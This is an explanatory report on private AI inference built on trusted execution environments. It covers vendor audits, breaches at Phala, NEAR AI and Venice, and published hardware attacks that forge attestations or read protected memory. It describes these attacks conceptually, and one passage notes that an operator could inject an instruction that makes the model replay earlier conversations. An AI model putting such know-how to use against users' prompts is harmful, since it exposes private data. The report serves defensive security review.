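NCC Group, a security firm hired by Google, spent 100 person-days on its review of the system, including 15 on the public report. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) concluded that the design strongly protects user data against a rogue employee, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still choose to expose the data to outsiders, for example by making its central authorization system approve a modified server. This guarantee is weaker than Google's own statement that the data is unavailable to anyone but the user, "including Google."

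The reviewers considered this power unavoidable because Google designs the chips that process the data. That seems right for the hardware but less convincing for the authorization system, since Apple, which also designs its own chips, has its customers' devices check a public log.

The review reported 11 findings, none above medium risk. The three medium-risk findings were two ways to exhaust a system's memory or other resources and a timing attack that might link a request to a user. The review excluded the AMD platform and the phone apps that use the service.

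It also showed that only Google, and auditors it gives internal access, could later check whether someone had compromised the system. The instructions for auditors did not explain how to confirm that the keys used to endorse the software were the right ones.

### Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta cannot read them, which makes it hard to offer AI summaries. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a solution that sends the messages to a confidential virtual machine, which processes them without storing them.

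Cloudflare, the network company, keeps the log of approved software and signs the reference values. The WhatsApp app checks Cloudflare's signature, so Meta can't approve a new server image by itself. NCC Group also reviewed this system, in a project of 115 person-days. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Security and Privacy Assessment* that Cloudflare's contract is with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users. Cloudflare's main reason not to collude with Meta is the damage to its reputation if anyone found out.

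A second firm, Trail of Bits, examined the system before launch. heise online's *Writing Help* adds the findings of the two reviews to get 49 vulnerabilities, 21 from NCC Group and 28 from Trail of Bits. This total counts some problems twice. For example, both teams found that the app accepted the firmware version a server reported without comparing it with the version in AMD's certificate.

The teams also disagreed about severity. NCC Group listed the lack of a freshness check on software approvals among its three most notable findings, because an attacker could have kept using an old image with known flaws. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) rates what appears to be the same problem as informational. Customers comparing audits should read the findings, not just count the severe ones.

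Trail of Bits rated eight of the 28 issues it found in WhatsApp's Private Inference as high severity. One was that outsiders could not reproduce the server image, and another was that the servers running the models did not verify the GPUs' attestation. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 issues and partly fixed four. It chose not to address the other eight, all of low or informational severity. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Meta had made progress on reproducing the image, but full reproducibility remained difficult.

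NCC Group did not examine the services or key management of Cloudflare, AMD, Nvidia or Fastly, which relays users' requests to hide their network addresses. The review also excluded the many software libraries the system uses. Users still have to trust Meta not to hide malicious behavior in the parts of the system that are not open source.

| | Apple's PCC | Google's Private AI Compute, at launch | Meta's Private Processing |
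|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can examine | Production binaries and some source code | Hashes of the server applications | A log of approved software, with some code still closed |
| What the user's device checks | That the software is in a public log | That the server can use a key that Google controls | That Cloudflare signed the reference value |
| Who has reviewed it | Auditors with early access, then any researcher who wishes to | NCC Group | NCC Group and Trail of Bits |

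### What a code reviewer looks for

Miller's basic method is to look for places where the machine's operator could change what runs, or what the program can reach, without the change appearing in the attestation. A reviewer also needs to know what the approved software does with a prompt when it works as intended.

Reviewers can start with logging, because engineers routinely record what a program was doing when it failed. Google had turned off crash dumps, which copy a program's memory to a file. But Anderson and colleagues saw that its crash tool still displayed programs' error messages, which would include any part of a prompt that a program wrote there. Google replied that its systems remove everything except fixed text from messages produced while handling user data. It has automated tests for this but can't rule out bugs.

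Reviewers also trace outbound connections. On WhatsApp's servers, NCC Group found that the virtual machine would set up network interfaces supplied by the hypervisor, which could have allowed private data to leak. Meta fixed this. Google's system had more than 370 connections to other internal services, and the reviewers only had time to check each one lightly. The rules restricting those connections help prevent accidents, but malicious software could ignore them.

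Remote administration would let staff access a machine after it has passed its checks. solstone's image has no remote login and no agent that accepts commands from the cloud operator. Google applies strict access rules while its service is running and looser ones before it starts, to allow repairs. NCC Group found the rules reasonable but did not examine how Google enforces them.

Code loaded after the measurement can be harder to spot. WhatsApp's servers read a settings file after the hardware had measured the software. A malicious Meta employee could have used that file to make the servers load extra code and record messages, and the attestation would still have been valid. Meta now restricts what the file can contain.

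The operator may also control settings that do not look like code. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's measurement left out tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system, so a malicious hypervisor could have described a fake device with access to protected memory and used it to extract messages or keys. Meta's new startup software verifies the tables. In Google's system, NCC Group could not tell whether some programs relied on configuration packages that the transparency log did not cover.

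Caches also matter because they can keep data after the customer has received an answer. solstone's model server saves recent prompts for each journal until newer data displaces them or the machine restarts. A second cache, for pictures, does not separate one customer's data from another's. jer and extro found this by reading the server's source code and plan to fix it.

### zkSecurity's audit of dstack

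In May and June 2025, two consultants from the security firm zkSecurity reviewed parts of dstack for its developer, Phala Network. They reported 14 findings, including one of high severity and seven of medium severity.

The most serious problem concerned the firmware that starts the virtual machine. dstack used a version whose designers had assumed that the hypervisor was trustworthy, although a confidential virtual machine is meant to protect against the hypervisor. Phala switched to a version designed for a hostile hypervisor.

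Another finding was that a measurement can be correct but cover too little. dstack measured the file that lists an application's containers, but developers could identify a container in that file by a label such as "latest" instead of by its hash. Anyone who controlled where the containers were stored could then replace one without changing the file. The machine would run the new program and still produce a valid attestation. Phala agreed to tell developers that they must use hashes in production. An auditor should check that the service being audited uses them.

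The host could also change two configuration files without affecting the measurement. zkSecurity recommended measuring them, but Phala considered this unnecessary and published its reasons. Phala did accept the finding that the host could read the logs of customers' containers by default, and planned to turn this access off in production.

The production image also contained an agent that lets a host run commands and read files inside a virtual machine. The host would have needed a special virtual device to start the agent. Adding one at launch would have changed the measurements, and the machine's configuration prevented adding one later. zkSecurity considered this protection brittle because a small configuration change could remove it. Phala deleted the agent.

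In dstack's default test setup, an application's startup script was part of the measured data, but the service that released encryption keys never compared the measurement with an approved value. A malicious host could have changed the script, received the application's keys and leaked its secrets. Phala responded by expanding its documentation.

The audit did not cover the key-release service or Phala's library for verifying Intel attestations, and the consultants recommended separate audits of both. They did notice that the library failed to check for revoked certificates, and Phala fixed this.

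These omissions matter because several companies depend on dstack. According to Miller, the private inference services of Phala and NEAR AI are built on it, and so is the encrypted service that Venice builds on them. As of November 2026, he knew of no other professional audit of the software in these services. The 2025 report did not cover the software that runs the models, so customers cannot treat it as a review of the whole service.

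### Reviewing code that keeps changing

An audit applies to the version the auditors read. Bakos Lang and colleagues warn that WhatsApp's code was still changing and that the launch version might differ from the one they reviewed. A provider that updates its servers every week could not commission a review of 100 person-days for each update.

A computer can do part of this work automatically by rebuilding an image, comparing its hash with the log and alerting someone when an unfamiliar version appears. NCC Group recommended that Google run periodic automated checks and build a tool to guide outside auditors through the process. Meta has introduced automated build pipelines that verify where each piece of software came from. These measures help establish which code is running, but a person or a capable AI system still has to judge whether the code is safe.

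Volunteers do much of this reading for the smaller services. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI's service, has reviewed every NEAR AI image since July 2026, dozens in all. This shows that frequent review is possible when the software is public, but the reviews missed two flaws that an attacker used that November. Volunteers can also stop at any time, and Miller knows of no private inference provider with a bug bounty that covers this software.

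A reproducible build reduces the work of repeat reviews, because the reviewer can focus on the source changes since the last version. A reviewer who has only the hashes can't distinguish a one-line correction from a new program.

### Secret binaries and chosen auditors

Some providers will not want to publish everything, perhaps for commercial reasons or because they worry that publishing their misuse filters would help people evade them. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a guide to dstack, notes that real applications often need to keep their code or data private. These providers could publish only the hashes and let an auditor of their choice examine the binaries confidentially.

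Private audits have advantages over publishing code. NCC Group's consultants read Google's and Meta's private source code and could question the engineers, which outside researchers usually can't do. Publishing code also doesn't guarantee that anyone competent will read it. For a customer who mainly fears a rogue employee, a good private audit combined with a log of hashes may be enough.

An audit commissioned by the provider is much weaker evidence if the customer distrusts the provider. The provider pays the auditor, sets the scope and decides whether to invite anyone back. Even a cooperative provider might not give the auditor full access. NCC Group lacked permission to inspect some of Google's crash data directly, so Google demonstrated its system by sharing a screen. NCC Group also could not confirm Google's claim that only three programs handled raw user data, and no outsider could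 repeat either check.

Publishing binaries without all the source, as Apple does, is a reasonable compromise because Apple can keep much of its source code private but can't choose who examines the software. Cohere plans to open its serving code. Meta chose NCC Group as a reviewer and gave it extensive access, but NCC Group still encouraged Meta to make the code for every component open source and every build reproducible.

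## Faults found in services that already use attestation

A TEE can fail to protect customers because someone extracts data or keys from the hardware, or because the provider uses the TEE badly. The provider might switch the protection off, run flawed software inside it, or leave an important key outside it. In 2026, researchers and attackers found faults of the second kind at Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, which all sell private inference. No public account of these cases describes anyone breaking into the Intel or Nvidia hardware.

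The three businesses all depend on dstack. Venice, a broader AI service, sends its encrypted requests to Phala's machines in a message format that NEAR AI designed.

### Phala's server in developer mode

Phala's *Private Inference* page describes privacy as "a property of the build, not a promise." Encrypted connections end inside the confidential virtual machine, so no program on the host should handle readable prompts, and customers can check the attestation before they send anything. In its June 2026 product announcement, *Private AI Gateway*, Phala also promises that the gateway will verify the machines behind it, refuse to forward a prompt if the check fails, and issue signed receipts.

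Miller reports, citing a post on X, that Phala was apparently one of the three unnamed providers that OpenRouter dropped after the Dragos canary study. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's traffic, but sent nothing after November 11, which fits Miller's account.

According to Miller, the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, so the TEE was not protecting the prompts. The attacker also had to break into systems outside the TEE, which they did through Phala's monitoring dashboard. Miller argues that a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack. This seems right for an intruder who came in through a dashboard, because the hardware is designed to keep even the machine's operator out of protected memory.

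Whether attestation would have exposed the problem depends on which machine the customer's software checked. A server that bypasses its TEE should fail a proper check. But someone who reaches Phala through a reseller may never run one, and someone who checks only Phala's gateway relies on the gateway to check the next machine. An audit in August found that the gateway recorded failed checks for Venice's requests and forwarded the prompts anyway. If the breached server was behind a gateway with the same setting, the customer's check could have passed.

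Before the breach, the open-source developer Steve Phillips had warned Phala that its production traffic was passing through software left in a development bypass mode. Miller calls the problems Phillips reported similar to the one behind the breach, but Phillips may not have found the same server. Phala has since published a detailed incident report, which Miller relies on for the role of the dashboard.

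Phala had also suffered a different attack outside the TEE that summer, on the cloud service where customers run their own confidential virtual machines. Phala (2026) explains that parts of its management interface let a user change a machine without checking that the user owned it. Between May 31 and June 1, an attacker used this flaw to replace the startup scripts on other customers' machines with one that copied their secrets. The machines then restarted and ran it.

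The hardware also worked in June, but the machine it protected was running a startup script that gave away its secrets. A customer's check before sending a prompt would have come too late. To prevent this, the system would have had to compare the new script with an approved version before releasing any secrets. zkSecurity's audit had found a similar gap in dstack's default test setup, but Phala blames the June fault on the missing ownership check.

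Phala fixed the bug, reversed the changes, banned the accounts involved and emailed the affected customers. Its *Security incident notice* (2026) told those customers to replace their machines and any secrets stored on them.

### The break-in at NEAR AI

NEAR AI advertises private inference that customers can verify, and publishes the code and deployment settings for it. The TEE was switched on, but an attacker got in through the software running inside it.

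NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on November 9, attributes the attack to a vulnerability in SGLang, the open-source program that served its models. The flaw let the attacker run code on one server and move into other parts of the company's infrastructure. On November 8, the attacker could have seen requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI does not say how many requests this affected.

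The attacker also took:

- account details, such as names and email addresses, for about 100 users, from a system behind a discontinued chat product
- chat histories, settings and logs from 18 customers' AI agents, which were on an older system outside the TEE

Two customers' access keys were also exposed in logs. NEAR AI found no sign that the attacker reached stored conversations or uploaded files from the chat product.

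Miller puts more of the responsibility on NEAR AI. SGLang has administrator functions for managing the model server, and one of them could run code. An administrator password is supposed to protect it, but NEAR AI's settings never included one. That left only NEAR AI's own proxy to block attackers, and between November 6 and 8 an attacker got past it using a bug. NEAR AI's report mentions neither the password nor the proxy. If Miller is right, other companies that ran SGLang with a password were probably much safer.

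A customer who connected during the attack would not have learned of it from attestation, because the server had started with the approved software and settings, which contained the weakness. NEAR AI acknowledges that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host but not from a flaw in the software running inside the protected environment.

Publishing the settings gave outsiders a chance to find the weakness first, and teemoon, the app company that reviews NEAR AI's images, nearly did. In August, it noted that SGLang's control functions required no password. In September, it added that only the proxy protected those functions from outside requests. It did not notice that one function could run code or that the proxy had a bug, and it later acknowledged that its audits had missed both.

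A control function without a password is worth fixing even if nobody has found a way to reach it. NEAR AI could have set a password in August without knowing about either of the flaws that teemoon missed. Miller does not say whether anyone at NEAR AI read the reviews before the attack.

After the attack, NEAR AI fixed SGLang on all its servers and reported the vulnerability to the project's developers. It revoked administrators' credentials and active sessions, replaced the agents' access tokens and took the chat product offline. It notified the users whose data it knew the attacker had taken. It also said it would now examine the model-serving software and the services around the TEE as rigorously as the TEE itself.

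### Bednar's August audit of Venice

Venice offers two modes that use TEEs. In the simpler one, Venice receives the prompt as plain text and passes it to a model inside a TEE. In the end-to-end encrypted mode, the customer's device encrypts the prompt, and only the TEE is supposed to be able to decrypt it. Phala, which supplies the infrastructure, described the launch as a move from "policy-based privacy to provable privacy."

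Juraj Bednar, a Slovak developer, wrote a program that runs on the customer's computer and encrypts requests to Venice. In August he spent a few days improving the program's checks and auditing Venice, and used the AI model Claude Opus 5 to verify his results. He published a summary on the social network Nostr as Juraj (2026).

Venice passes the encrypted prompt to a gateway that Phala runs inside a TEE. The gateway decrypts the prompt and sends it through a router to a machine with a GPU. The customer's software checks only the gateway, but the gateway's attested code checks the next machine and ties the connection to the key in that machine's attestation. Bednar downloaded the next machine's evidence and verified that it was genuine.

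He also found several gaps, listed here from his summary and from the longer article by Bednar, *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*.

| What Bednar found | What it could allow | What the evidence shows a customer |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway's startup script can install a key for remote administration | Whoever holds the key could read every prompt | Nothing about whether the script installed one |
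| Nobody measures the software that serves the model | That software could save prompts | Nothing about that software |
| The gateway forwards prompts even if the next machine fails its check | A prompt could reach an unverified machine | A failed check, in a receipt for the request |
| The gateway compiles its program at startup, using stored files that nobody measures | The program could differ from the reviewed source | The version of the source, but not the finished program |
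| The gateway runs an unpublished development version of its operating system | Outsiders cannot rebuild the system to see what starts | A measurement with no public image to compare it with |
| The gateway does not publish the nonce it sends the next machine | An auditor cannot rule out old, recorded evidence | Genuine evidence of uncertain age |
| The settings allow public logs and detailed error messages | Parts of failed requests could leak | The settings themselves |

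Bednar considered the first two gaps the most important for confidentiality. He argued that the attestation would look the same even if someone had installed an administrator's key or saved prompts, but he did not show that anyone had done either.

The third gap conflicts with what Phala announced in June. The gateway could refuse to forward a prompt after a failed check, but this feature was turned off for the address Venice used. Customers could not turn it on because Venice's interface rejected the option.

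The processor correctly signed a statement about the gateway, but the statement covered less than a customer might assume from the words "private inference". Again, none of this required a flaw in Intel's hardware. Bednar still thought the service gave customers much more evidence than an ordinary promise not to log. He concluded that Venice "genuinely cannot read your prompts", while Phala could read them if someone had installed an administrator's key or the software on the GPU machine kept logs.

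The encrypted mode also could not carry the structured instructions that AI agents use to call other software, and Bednar found that a coding agent stopped working after a few exchanges. A developer who needs agents might therefore switch to Venice's simpler mode, in which Venice can read the prompt.

### The key outside Venice's encryption

Bednar's conclusion about Venice held for less than four months. On November 25, the security researcher KTibow, who investigates which providers serve the models that other companies resell, described a flaw in how the encrypted mode returns answers.

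The customer's software sends a public key with each request, and the TEE uses that key to encrypt the answer. The prompt is encrypted, but the key is in a header, a labeled field outside the encrypted part of the message. According to Miller, Venice's server rewrites this header on every request. A dishonest employee or an intruder on that server could substitute their own key and read the answer.

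KTibow added that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction that makes the model repeat the earlier conversation. The flaw would then expose prompts as well as answers, contrary to what Bednar concluded in August. The finding is not evidence that either company has read a customer's conversation.

During such an attack, the TEE would work normally, running the approved software and encrypting the answer with the key it had received. Attestation lets the customer confirm which machine holds the key for encrypting prompts, but here the machine had no way to check that the key for the answer came from the customer.

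Venice sensibly advises customers to make the usual attestation checks themselves rather than rely on its server's statement that a machine has passed. A customer who follows this advice could still be exposed to the flaw, because the checks cover the machine but not the key for the answer.

Venice's instructions list that key among the request's headers, and Miller cites Venice's documentation for the rewriting. Phala keeps the format only as a legacy option. Neither Miller nor Bednar describes a reply from Venice.

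### Why four reviews missed the flaw

Volunteers had reviewed the same code four times since March without reporting the problem. Miller discloses that he did one of the reviews and Bednar did two.

Reviewers may have missed the replacement of a customer's key partly because of where they were looking. Miller's method of looking for changes the attestation would not show works well for finding an unmeasured program or a hidden administrator's key. Replacing the customer's key changes neither the software nor the attestation, so a reviewer could trace the whole chain of evidence correctly and still miss it.

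Customers should therefore be cautious about relying on the number of reviews. Four reviewers who use similar methods can have the same blind spot, and their four clean reports then provide little more assurance than one. A reviewer who examines a different question, such as what the reseller can change in a message, may be more useful than a fifth reviewer of the attestation.

The misses alone make the record look worse than it is, because outsiders were able to find these faults using public code and evidence. Phillips reported bypass modes at Phala, teemoon recorded the missing password at NEAR AI, Bednar found the gaps in Phala's gateway, and KTibow found the exposed key. They would have had much less to examine at an ordinary closed service.

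### What a customer could have checked

A customer with some technical knowledge could have found the weak setting on Venice's route by asking Phala whether its gateway refused to forward prompts after a failed check, and then looking at the receipts. The receipts would have shown the problem only after a prompt had been sent. Finding that a production server was in a bypass mode required following the traffic beyond the gateway. The weakness in the monitoring dashboard was probably visible only to Phala or to someone testing its systems with permission.

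A NEAR AI customer could have read teemoon's reviews and asked why the control functions had no password, without knowing how to attack SGLang. It took an expert to recognize that one function could run code and to find the bug in the proxy.

Customers could have learned from Venice's documentation that the simpler mode exposes prompts to Venice, and from Bednar's audit that Phala's gateway decrypts prompts in the encrypted mode. They could also have seen that the key for the answer was outside the encryption, but most would have had no reason to find this alarming, and several experienced reviewers didn't find it alarming either.

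Software such as Bednar's can check the attestation and encrypt each prompt automatically, and some applications run the same checks in the user's browser. Bednar also points to Miller's public dashboard, which tests about twenty private inference providers every day and compares what their attestations prove with what the companies claim. A daily test could catch a provider that switches to a development image, but it would miss flaws that Miller does not yet know to look for.

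## Attacks on the trusted hardware itself

The weaknesses at Phala, NEAR AI and Venice were in software, settings and message formats. Researchers have also broken the isolation inside Intel's and AMD's processors, and some have forged the signed evidence that customers check before sending a prompt.

The attacks differ in the access they need. The least demanding need only an ordinary program running on the same server. Most published software attacks need control of the host, meaning the hypervisor and sometimes the firmware that starts the server. A provider or cloud operator has this control, and so does an intruder who takes over their systems. The remaining attacks need physical access to the machine.

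Some attacks reveal data, such as a prompt, while others break integrity, which lets the attacker alter a program or its data inside the TEE. Forged attestations are usually the most serious result, because the customer's software will then send prompts to a machine with no protection. In the table, SGX is Intel's technology for isolating a single program.

| Attack | Access needed | What it exposed |
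|---|---|---|
| Downfall (2023) | A program on the same machine | Data on Intel processors, including SGX |
| CacheWarp (2023) | Control of the host | Integrity on AMD |
| Heckler (2024) | Control of the host | Data and integrity on AMD and Intel |
| TDXdown (2024) | Control of the host | Data on Intel |
| AMD microcode flaw (2025) | Control of the host | Data and integrity on AMD |
| StackWarp (2026) | Control of the host | Integrity on AMD |
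| Fabricked (2026) | Control of the host | Data, integrity and forged attestations on AMD |
| BadFuse (2026) | Control of the host and its firmware | The secret behind attestation keys on older AMD chips |
| Skyfall (2026) | Control of the host | Data on AMD |
| Mior (2026) | Control of the host and its firmware | Data, integrity and forged attestations on AMD |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical | Attestation keys for Intel SGX |
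| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical | Data and integrity on AMD and Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical, plus control of the host | Attestation keys on Intel, other secret keys on AMD |
| DDRop (2026) | Physical, plus control of the host | Integrity on AMD and Intel, forged attestations on Intel |

### Software attacks on confidential virtual machines

CacheWarp was the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk. It let a malicious hypervisor undo recent changes to a virtual machine's memory, so programs running in that machine continued from an outdated state.

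The Heckler attack worked on both AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines. SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* explains that the hypervisor sends the virtual machine false interrupts (signals that make a processor stop and deal with an event). These can change what a program does and expose its data. The attack exploits how the virtual machine's own operating system handles interrupts, so a new processor is not the only possible remedy. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, suggest dividing the virtual machine into privilege levels so that less of it is exposed to the hypervisor.

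TDXdown let a malicious hypervisor run an Intel confidential virtual machine in tiny steps, despite Intel's built-in countermeasure. Watching a program step by step can reveal secrets such as encryption keys. Intel fixed the countermeasure in an update to its TDX module, the software that manages these machines.

The AMD flaw that Google found in 2025 was in how processors check updates to their microcode, the low-level instructions that control the processor. The check used an insecure hash function, so an attacker who controlled the host could load their own microcode. Every other protection on the chip depends on the microcode being AMD's.

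Researchers at ETH Zurich have repeatedly attacked the way AMD's Secure Processor prepares a server. Before any confidential virtual machine starts, the Secure Processor has to set up a table recording who owns each page of memory. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) undermined that table with a single write. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) misdirected traffic on the connections inside the processor, so the Secure Processor treated the protections as set up when they were not. The researchers could then read and change the victim's memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack worked every time.

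Two more attacks on these internal connections followed. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) tricked the Secure Processor into writing values the attacker chose. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that again lets a malicious host read and alter confidential virtual machines and forge their reports. Three successful attacks in one year suggest that AMD's updates have fixed particular mistakes in a part of the design that is hard to secure.

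StackWarp affects five generations of AMD processors, from Zen 1 to Zen 5. Its discoverers at the German research center CISPA demonstrated it against RSA encryption keys, a remote-login program and a program that grants administrator rights. The attack uses a feature that lets two programs share one processor core. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) concludes that leaving this feature on undermines SEV-SNP's integrity guarantees. AMD has released microcode patches for the flaw. *SKYFALL* describes an attack that only reads data, in which privileged software can recover pieces of a confidential virtual machine's data from the processor's cache.

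Most of these results concern AMD, but that is weak evidence that Intel's machines are safer. One research group found many of the AMD flaws by repeatedly studying the same component, and the physical attacks described below damaged Intel's attestation more than AMD's.

A hypervisor that can see a virtual machine's encrypted memory can infer what the program is doing by watching which parts change, without decrypting it. Shen and Qin cite *CipherSteal*, a 2025 paper that used this kind of leak to steal the input data of neural networks running in TEEs. Unmitigated Risk lists another attack, HyperTheft, that extracted a model's weights. The Ciphertext Hiding feature in AMD's newest processors stops the hypervisor from seeing the encrypted memory.

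AMD puts much of the responsibility for preventing other indirect leaks on software developers. In *TDXRay* (2026), a response to research on such leaks, AMD reports no new vulnerability in its products and advises developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secret data. A customer would need a code reviewer to find out whether the developers of a model server followed this advice.

### Deterministic encryption and the first cheap physical attacks

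Memory encryption is meant to keep data secret from anyone who reads the traffic between the processor and the memory chips. But Intel's and AMD's server processors use deterministic encryption, which turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext until the key changes. An observer without the key can see when a value at an address repeats, and can sometimes identify the value by comparing its ciphertext with that of known values.

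Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers did not have this weakness, because its encryption varied with every write. It also detected when an attacker put old data back. However, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that it protected at most 512 megabytes, while the server version had to cover up to a terabyte. Intel gave up the stronger guarantees to make that possible. Wilke's 2025 thesis on Intel's and AMD's TEEs also identified deterministic encryption without integrity or freshness protection as a source of leaks.

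WireTap and Battering RAM exploited this weakness in 2025 on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Both used an interposer, a small device between the processor and a memory module.

WireTap only read the encrypted traffic. Its discoverers extracted the keys that sign SGX attestations, and told The Hacker News (2025) that anyone who did this could pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code unprotected. Battering RAM interfered with the traffic, redirecting protected addresses to locations the attacker controlled, which let the attacker corrupt memory or restore old contents. It worked against AMD's SEV-SNP as well as SGX, and the device cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the team's university in Belgium.

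Battering RAM also showed that such problems are hard to fix with software. The same team had published a related attack, BadRAM, in 2024, and Intel and AMD had responded with updates that check the memory during startup. The new device behaved normally during startup and began redirecting addresses afterwards.

Neither attack worked on DDR5 memory, so a provider could have avoided both by moving to newer servers that use it. A few weeks later, TEE.fail showed that servers with DDR5 could also be attacked.

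### TEE.fail

Chuang and colleagues, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik, disclosed TEE.fail on October 28, 2025, the first attack to break the TEEs of DDR5 servers by reading their memory traffic. They tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists fourth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6.

Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000 and concluded that computer hobbyists could do the same. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which anyone who owns the server already has.

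The most serious damage was to Intel's attestation. Evidence from both SGX and TDX depends on a key held by a single Intel-signed program. The researchers extracted this key from a machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date, which let them sign attestation evidence for software running outside any TEE. A customer who checked the signature, certificates, firmware version and measurement would have found nothing wrong, because the attacker could choose the contents of the evidence and sign it with a genuine key.

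On AMD's processors, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it was running inside a confidential virtual machine. Ciphertext Hiding was on but did not stop them, because it hides encrypted memory only from the hypervisor, and they were reading it from the memory connection. This matters to customers because a server's private keys protect the connection that carries their prompts.

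TEE.fail also undermined Nvidia's GPU attestation without breaking the GPU. Customers rely on the CPU's evidence to know that a GPU belongs to the machine handling their prompt. Once the researchers could forge the CPU's evidence, they presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications built on dstack, one of them an interface to a language model, passed Nvidia's check this way while running with no TEE protection.

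That result is directly relevant to the private inference services that depend on dstack, though it doesn't mean that anyone has attacked them this way. A customer who sees valid CPU and GPU evidence still needs a reason to believe that nobody has tampered with the machine or forged its evidence.

Protecting the attestation key alone would not be enough. The researchers also attacked Secret, a blockchain network that uses SGX to keep its contracts confidential. All its validators, the computers that run the network, share one master key. The researchers obtained this master key by extracting a key other than the attestation key from one validator, which broke the confidentiality of the whole network. A provider that shares one decryption key among many machines would be taking a similar risk.

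### DDRop

In September 2026, a group that included some of the Battering RAM researchers published *DDRop*, which describes an attack that interferes with DDR5 memory instead of only reading it (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). Their device makes some writes to memory disappear, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. They compare encrypted memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. If someone stops the owner from writing a new line, the old line is still there and looks valid.

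The device costs less than $200 to build, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, and works at the memory's normal speed, which makes it harder to notice than earlier DDR5 equipment. It interferes with confidential virtual machines on both Intel and AMD processors. On Intel's TDX, the researchers also switched a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and forged attestation reports. A customer who checks the report for debug mode can't catch this if the report is forged.

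### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD do not regard these physical attacks as failures of their products. Intel wrote that TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement that such attacks were out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigation and cites the technical paper in which AMD set out SEV-SNP's limits. Red Hot Cyber reports that Arm took the same position on its own technology after the Battering RAM team contacted it. Nvidia's threat model also excludes physical attacks.

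The chipmakers have a reasonable case for this exclusion. AMD published that paper in 2020, so the exclusion predates TEE.fail. Server TEEs are meant for data centers, where guards, cameras and locked cages keep most people away from the machines. Stronger encryption for a terabyte of memory would also slow every customer's work to stop an attack that few people have the access to carry out.

Researchers reply that this leaves out much of what people use TEEs for. The Battering RAM team points out that memory encryption is meant to stop someone with access to the memory. Chuang and colleagues add that many applications use TEEs so that customers don't have to trust the operator, yet the chipmakers rely on that same operator for physical security. Some blockchain networks let anyone with a valid attestation join, so an attacker can carry out the attack at home. Security researcher Bruce Schneier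 acknowledged that the attacks needed physical access but wrote that this is ["exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against"](Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*).

Schneier's reply overstates what Intel and AMD promised, but it describes well what many customers think they are buying. TEE.fail advises that people who use TEEs must make sure they trust their cloud operator.

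### When the provider owns the machine

A provider that owns its servers meets every condition for these attacks, because it controls the software and its staff can open the machines without being interrupted. A customer who mainly fears that such a provider will deliberately read prompts cannot rule this out with a valid attestation, because the chipmakers' exclusion covers that case.

The Confidential Computing Consortium aimed to make reading a TEE's contents too expensive to be worthwhile. Tampering with every server in a large fleet might still be too much trouble. But a provider that stole one Intel attestation key could use it to sign false evidence for other machines, so a larger fleet would not make the attack more expensive.

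Attestation remains useful against other threats. A remote intruder cannot insert a device into a server, and an engineer who can log in to the machines may have no access to the building. A provider that wanted to cheat would need employees to carry out the tampering and keep quiet about it.

If the provider rents its servers from a cloud company, tampering with them requires help from that company or one of its technicians. This makes the customer safer, but only if the prompt goes to those servers. A dishonest provider could buy a server, extract its key, and send customers attestation evidence from that server instead. The customer would not notice, because ordinary attestation does not identify where a machine is.

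### Patches and stolen keys

AMD has issued firmware or microcode updates for CacheWarp, the microcode flaw, RMPocalypse, Fabricked and StackWarp, according to Shen and Qin. Each update raises the version number in the attestation, so customers can exclude machines without the update by requiring a minimum version.

Firmware fixes can take months to arrive. The Hacker News reported on November 13, 2026, that AMD had listed fixes for Mior and Skyfall dated August 12, but planned to give server makers the complete firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. Server owners then have to get the update from their server maker. Until an AI provider can install the fix, its customers can only accept the risk or send sensitive prompts elsewhere.

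A minimum version also helps only if an attacker can't lie about the version. AMD tries to ensure this by deriving a different signing key for each one. Shen and Qin describe a chain that starts from a secret seed in the chip:

seed for version *v* − 1 = H(seed for version *v*)

Someone who breaks into old firmware can work out the keys for even older versions, but not for newer ones, because the hash function H is impractical to reverse. The security of the chain depends on the seed at the top.

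Shen and Qin extracted that seed from Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, using only software. Their attack, BadFuse, let them forge valid reports for any firmware version, including versions released to fix the flaws they had used. AMD replied that it saw no need for action because the attack depended on a vulnerability it had already disclosed. That reply is unconvincing because AMD designed the version-specific keys to remain secure even if attackers exploited old firmware.

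Customers who do not need Milan processors can protect themselves by accepting only the processor family their provider uses, since each family has its own AMD certificate.

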